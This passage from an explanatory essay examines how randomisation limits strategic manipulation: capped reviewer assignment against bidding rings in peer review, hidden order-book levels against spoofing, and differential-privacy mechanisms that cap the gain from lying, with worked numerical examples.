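The software then turns these probabilities into an assignment that gives every paper exactly $\ell$ reviewers. It finds a loop of reviewers and papers whose pairings are still undecided, and shifts probability around the loop until at least one pairing becomes certain or impossible. It picks the direction of the shift at random, with odds that keep each pairing's original probability of being in the final assignment. It repeats these steps until every pairing is settled. With two papers, two reviewers and a probability of 0.5 for each pairing, this is one coin toss between the two possible assignments.

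Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Capping the probability of every reviewer-paper pairing at 0.5 kept 90.8 per cent of the highest possible similarity. They also simulated a reviewer who bids for one target paper and marks every other paper as uninteresting. Under the usual deterministic software, bidding this way raised the eighth-closest match's chance of getting the target paper from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave even the hundredth-closest a chance of more than 25 per cent. With the cap, no manipulator's chance exceeded 50 per cent.

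Whether the ceiling is worth a 9.2 per cent loss in similarity depends on how many reviews manipulators would capture without it and how much harm those reviews would do. If similarity is a fair measure of value, and an average review is worth 1, the loss is 0.092 per review. If manipulators would be certain of capturing a share $w$ of all reviews without the ceiling, and each captured review does harm $h$, the ceiling prevents at least $wh/2$ of harm per review. It is therefore worthwhile when $wh$ exceeds 0.184. If a dishonest review does as much harm as two average reviews do good, this means a $w$ of more than about 9 per cent. If it does as much harm as 20 average reviews do good, the threshold is about 0.9 per cent.

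A conference can lower the cost by capping only the risky pairings. Jecmen and colleagues let organisers estimate the probability $W_{rp}$ that a reviewer would review a given paper dishonestly, and choose the highest acceptable probability $\lambda$ that a dishonest pairing happens. The ceiling is then

$$Q_{rp} = \min\{\lambda / W_{rp},\; 1\}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, a reviewer whose probability of dishonesty is 2 per cent needs no ceiling, one at 10 per cent gets a ceiling of 0.5, and one at 50 per cent gets a ceiling of 0.1. This method uses a hostile share more directly than any of the others. But the organisers still have to choose $\lambda$, and the formula doesn't determine how much similarity they should give up for a lower one.

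### What a cap on single pairings misses

A ceiling on the probability of each pairing doesn't protect a paper against a large group of colluders. If a paper needs three reviewers and the ceiling is 0.5, six colluders with the highest similarity scores can each be assigned to it with probability 0.5, and together they fill all three places. Jecmen and colleagues also propose limiting the expected number of dishonest reviewers on each paper, and not assigning two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, to the same paper. In their test with random groups of 15, the second constraint didn't reduce similarity any further.

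Group membership is less useful when the colluders are strangers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public social media posts by reviewers looking for partners to bid on each other's papers. In the paper's simulation, such a deal between two people raised acceptance probability by 3.2 percentage points.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences of up to 10,000 reviewers. When the software ignored bids and assigned reviewers at random, a ring of 20 won 0.243 per cent of its papers through collusion. When the software granted 30 per cent of the bids that ring members made for each other's papers, the ring won 71.0 per cent. A ceiling of 0.5 on the probability of each pairing would allow more than 30 per cent of such bids to succeed, so organisers who worry about rings need a lower ceiling or less weight on bids. But the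 ceiling must be high enough to give each paper all its reviewers. One of the conferences in Jecmen and colleagues' data had only 24 reviewers, so a ceiling of 0.1 would give each paper an average of at most 2.4 reviewers when it needs three.

A uniform ceiling also randomises assignments where doing so greatly reduces similarity. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) replaces $F_{rp}$ in the objective with a curved function $f(F_{rp})$ that rewards the first units of probability more than later ones. Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, the best candidate has a similarity of 1, and $f(x) = x - x^2/4$. If the second-best candidate has a similarity of 0.9, the best one gets the paper with probability 0.58. If the second-best has a similarity of only 0.5, the best one is certain to get it. The method therefore adds chance mainly where it reduces similarity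 little, but a colluder whose similarity is far above everyone else's can still count on getting the paper unless the conference also keeps a ceiling.

*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines the curve with a ceiling and penalizes assigning two people to each other's papers when both bid for them. Its program handles more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes. Xing and Brian point out that a ring of three reviewers can avoid rules against direct swaps, because A can review B's paper, B can review C's and C can review A's.

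Conferences have used randomised assignment. Martin Saveski and colleagues studied reviews from a 2021 workshop and from AAAI 2022, a large AI conference, and estimated that randomising reduced review quality only marginally. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much manipulation it prevented. Jecmen and colleagues say this can't be measured in a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were manipulating their assignments.

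### Hiding part of an order book

Stock exchanges face a similar choice about how much to reveal. A limit order book lists the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell, and many traders use it to judge demand. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) defines spoofing as placing large orders on one side of the book to mislead others about supply and demand and trigger trades on the other side. For example, a spoofer who wants to sell might place large buy orders that she plans to cancel. Other traders see apparent demand and raise their bids, and she sells to them.

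In 2018, Xintong Wang, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Michael Wellman proposed that an exchange hide a chosen number of price levels on each side of the order book, starting with the best prices. This "cloaking" makes it harder for a spoofer to place a convincing fake order safely, because she can't see how close it is to being filled. But it also hides real orders from honest traders. In their simulated markets, cloaking helped traders overall only under some conditions.

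The exchange has to weigh the same two terms as the store owner. The first two columns of figures in the table are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Levels hidden | Daily cost to honest traders | Spoofing loss on a day with a spoofer | Total, spoofer on 10% of days | Total, spoofer on 50% of days | Total, spoofer every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
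| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 |

With these figures, the exchange should hide no levels if a spoofer appears on 10% of days, one level if she appears on half of days, and two if she appears every day.

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books* cites an earlier finding that spoofing is more likely when trading is heavy, which suggests hiding more levels at busy times. It also cites an earlier finding that spoofers place their orders deep in the book. If so, hiding only the best prices may leave many fake orders in view, and the spoofing loss would fall more slowly than it does in the table.

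### Limiting how much one report can matter

Suppose 1,000 residents of a town rate ten possible sites for a library from 0 to 1, and the town picks the site with the highest total. A resident who slightly prefers one of the two leading sites can exaggerate by rating it 1 and the other 0. The town could reduce the gain from exaggerating by choosing the site partly at random, so that no single rating has much effect.

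In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed how to control this effect with a standard from data protection. A randomised rule is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. Let $t$ be a person's true report, $t'$ a false one, and $u(o) \ge 0$ what outcome $o$ is worth to her. Then, as Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, explains, her expected payoff obeys

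$$\sum_o u(o)\Pr(o \mid t') \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\sum_o u(o)\Pr(o \mid t).$$

When a mechanism is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, lying can raise a participant's expected payoff by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 10.5 per cent when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) notes that this holds for every possible utility function, so the designer doesn't have to know what anyone wants. A group of $k$ people who lie together can gain more, up to a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so ten colluders facing $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could in principle multiply their expected payoff by up to about 2.7.

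McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism is a rule that meets this standard. If $s(o)$ is the score that the reports give to outcome $o$, and $\Delta$ is the most that one report can change any score, the mechanism picks each outcome with probability

$$\Pr(o) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, s(o)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

An entropy bonus of $\tau = 2\Delta/\varepsilon$ produces this same rule. With $m$ possible outcomes, the expected score is at most $(2\Delta/\varepsilon)\ln m$ below the best score. For the library, $\Delta$ is 1 and $m$ is 10.

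| $\varepsilon$ | Most that one person can gain by lying | Largest average loss per resident, 1,000 residents | Largest average loss per resident, 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172% | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.005 |

The loss in quality depends heavily on the number of people. A city of 100,000 can nearly remove the incentive to lie for a loss of at most 0.005 per resident. In a town of 1,000, the loss with the same $\varepsilon$ could be nearly half the full range of ratings.

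If the effort or risk of discovery makes lying as bad for each person as losing at least a fraction $c$ of her truthful payoff, the town can set $\varepsilon$ as high as $\ln(1+c)$ and nobody gains by lying. For $c = 0.05$, this gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.049$. Setting this limit is like keeping the odds of acceptance from rising faster than the burden of manipulation.

When lying carries no penalty, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The inequality also holds with $t$ and $t'$ swapped, so nobody gains much by telling the truth either. A resident loses little by filling in the form at random, and if many residents do so, the scores become uninformative.

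Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, designed a mechanism that solves this problem for decisions in which no single person matters much. If people's values are private, it is fully strategyproof and needs no payments, and the quality lost is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ people. One way to reach such a rate is to use, with a small probability, a different rule under which any lie costs the liar at least $g$. That probability has to be about $\varepsilon/g$ to cancel the gain from lying. If those draws waste the whole decision, the average loss per person is at most about

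$$\frac{\varepsilon}{g} + \frac{2\ln m}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The first term rises with $\varepsilon$ and the second falls, so here the best $\varepsilon$ is an intermediate value given by the marginal condition. With $m = 10$, $g = 0.5$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.015 and the loss is about 0.06. With a hundred times as many people, the loss is a tenth as large.

### What each method requires the designer to know

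| Method | What the designer sets | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing quality against exploitation | The odds of each action | The hostile share, the routine payoffs, and how the adversary will respond |
| Entropy above a floor | The lowest acceptable reward | The routine payoffs |
| Capped assignment | The highest probability of any pairing | How well reviewers match papers, and who is likely to be dishonest if the caps are to differ |
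| Cloaked order book | The number of hidden price levels | How honest traders use the book and how spoofers adapt |
| Exponential mechanism | The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ | How far one report can change a score, and how small a gain would tempt someone to lie |

Only the first method finds the best level of uncertainty, and it needs the most information. The cap and the privacy parameter limit what a single manipulator can achieve, whatever their goal. They suit cases where the designer can't describe the adversary, but someone still has to judge how much decision quality to give up for that protection. A designer with even a rough estimate of the share of participants who are hostile can check that judgement, as in the break-even calculation for peer review.

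### When the hostile share is uncertain

The store owner doesn't need to know $q$ exactly. If he chooses the worse of his two best rules, he loses $0.25\,|q-0.4|$ a night, which is only 0.025 when $q$ is 0.5.

Suppose he thinks that $q$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. For any given rule, his value is linear in $q$, so if he cares about the average result, he can use the mean of 0.45. That is above 0.4, so the robot should guard A with probability 3/4, for an expected value of −0.0375. If he could learn $q$ first, he would have the robot always guard A when $q$ is 0.2 and guard A with probability 3/4 when $q$ is 0.7, for an average of −0.0125. Learning $q$ is therefore worth at most 0.025 a night to him.

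He might instead want to limit how far he could fall short of the best choice in either case. Always guarding A falls short by 0.075 if $q$ is 0.7, and the mixture falls short by 0.05 if $q$ is 0.2. Guarding A with probability 0.85 falls short by only 0.03 in either case. This probability is never the best one for a known $q$, so uncertainty about the hostile share can justify an intermediate probability that the basic calculation rules out.

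### When the payoffs are uncertain

An owner who is unsure of the payoffs should again leave a margin for error, here by guarding A a little more often. When $q = 0.5$, he loses an extra 0.005 a night if he sets $p$ at 0.80 instead of 0.75, because the thief still robs B. If he sets it at 0.70, he loses an extra 0.095, because the thief switches to A.

*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies defenders who have to predict the payoffs, such as a ranger who estimates where elephants are before committing to patrols. The poachers know where the elephants are. The paper proves that a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse result.

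The earlier example of the thief who gains 1.1 at A and 1 at B shows how this happens. There is no routine work, and the owner commits to odds that he thinks are just enough to steer the thief to B.

| Owner's estimate of the thief's gain at A | Error | Probability of guarding A | Thief robs | Owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | A | 1.46 |
| 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.57 | B | 0.57 |

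The second estimate is four times as far from the truth, but it falls on the safe side of the point where the thief switches.

Such points become common as games grow. For a class of games with $N$ actions per side, Handina and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of possible strategies that lie within $1/(2N)$ of a point where the adversary switches. The bound rises towards 51 per cent as $N$ grows, although the distance shrinks. The theorem doesn't measure how much a defender loses at these points, as they acknowledge. They propose training the predictor on the results of the defender's decisions instead of on accuracy. In experiments on wildlife protection and infrastructure security, this gave better results despite larger prediction errors. However, it requires a reliable model of how the adversary will respond, so some of the uncertainty moves to that model.

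### When the rule changes how many adversaries appear

The calculations so far treat $q$ as fixed, but adversaries may stay away when a rule leaves them little to gain. Suppose that the time and risk of each trip amount to a loss of 0.8 for the thief, and that he is free on 30 per cent of nights. If the robot always guards A, he can take 1 from B, so he comes every free night and the owner's value is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. If the robot guards A with probability 0.79, the thief expects at most 0.79 from either store, so he stays at home and the owner's value is 0.316. Under the earlier formula, with $q$ fixed at 0.3, the owner would have had the robot always guard A.

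To allow for this, the designer has to minimise $D(x) + q(x)\,L(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the hostile share that rule $x$ would attract. Past records give $q(x)$ only for rules already tried. An owner who randomises, sees no thefts for a year and concludes that $q$ is zero will go back to guarding A every night, and the thief will return.

In peer review, randomness may also stop collusion from forming. Xing and Brian point out that a colluder who has been given a partner's paper gains nothing by praising it, because the partner decides separately how to review hers. Strangers keep such bargains only if they expect to deal with each other again and can tell who cheated. Suppose a colluder thinks her partner is equally likely to bid for her paper as promised or not to bid at all, and then learns that he didn't get it. If a bid succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and nobody gets the paper without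 bidding, the chance that he kept his word falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If a cap reduces the success rate to 50 per cent, that chance falls only to 33 per cent. Cheats can then more plausibly blame the cap, so the threat of dropping them is less effective.

An estimate that ignores this effect will undervalue the cap, but the effect would be difficult to measure. None of the detectors that Xing and Brian tested scored above 0.322 against colluders who disguised their bids, on a scale where 1 means catching every colluder and accusing nobody else. In their simulation, collusion displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so organisers who watch only average quality could miss most of the harm. Organisers may have to choose a cap that works tolerably well across a wide range of hostile shares.
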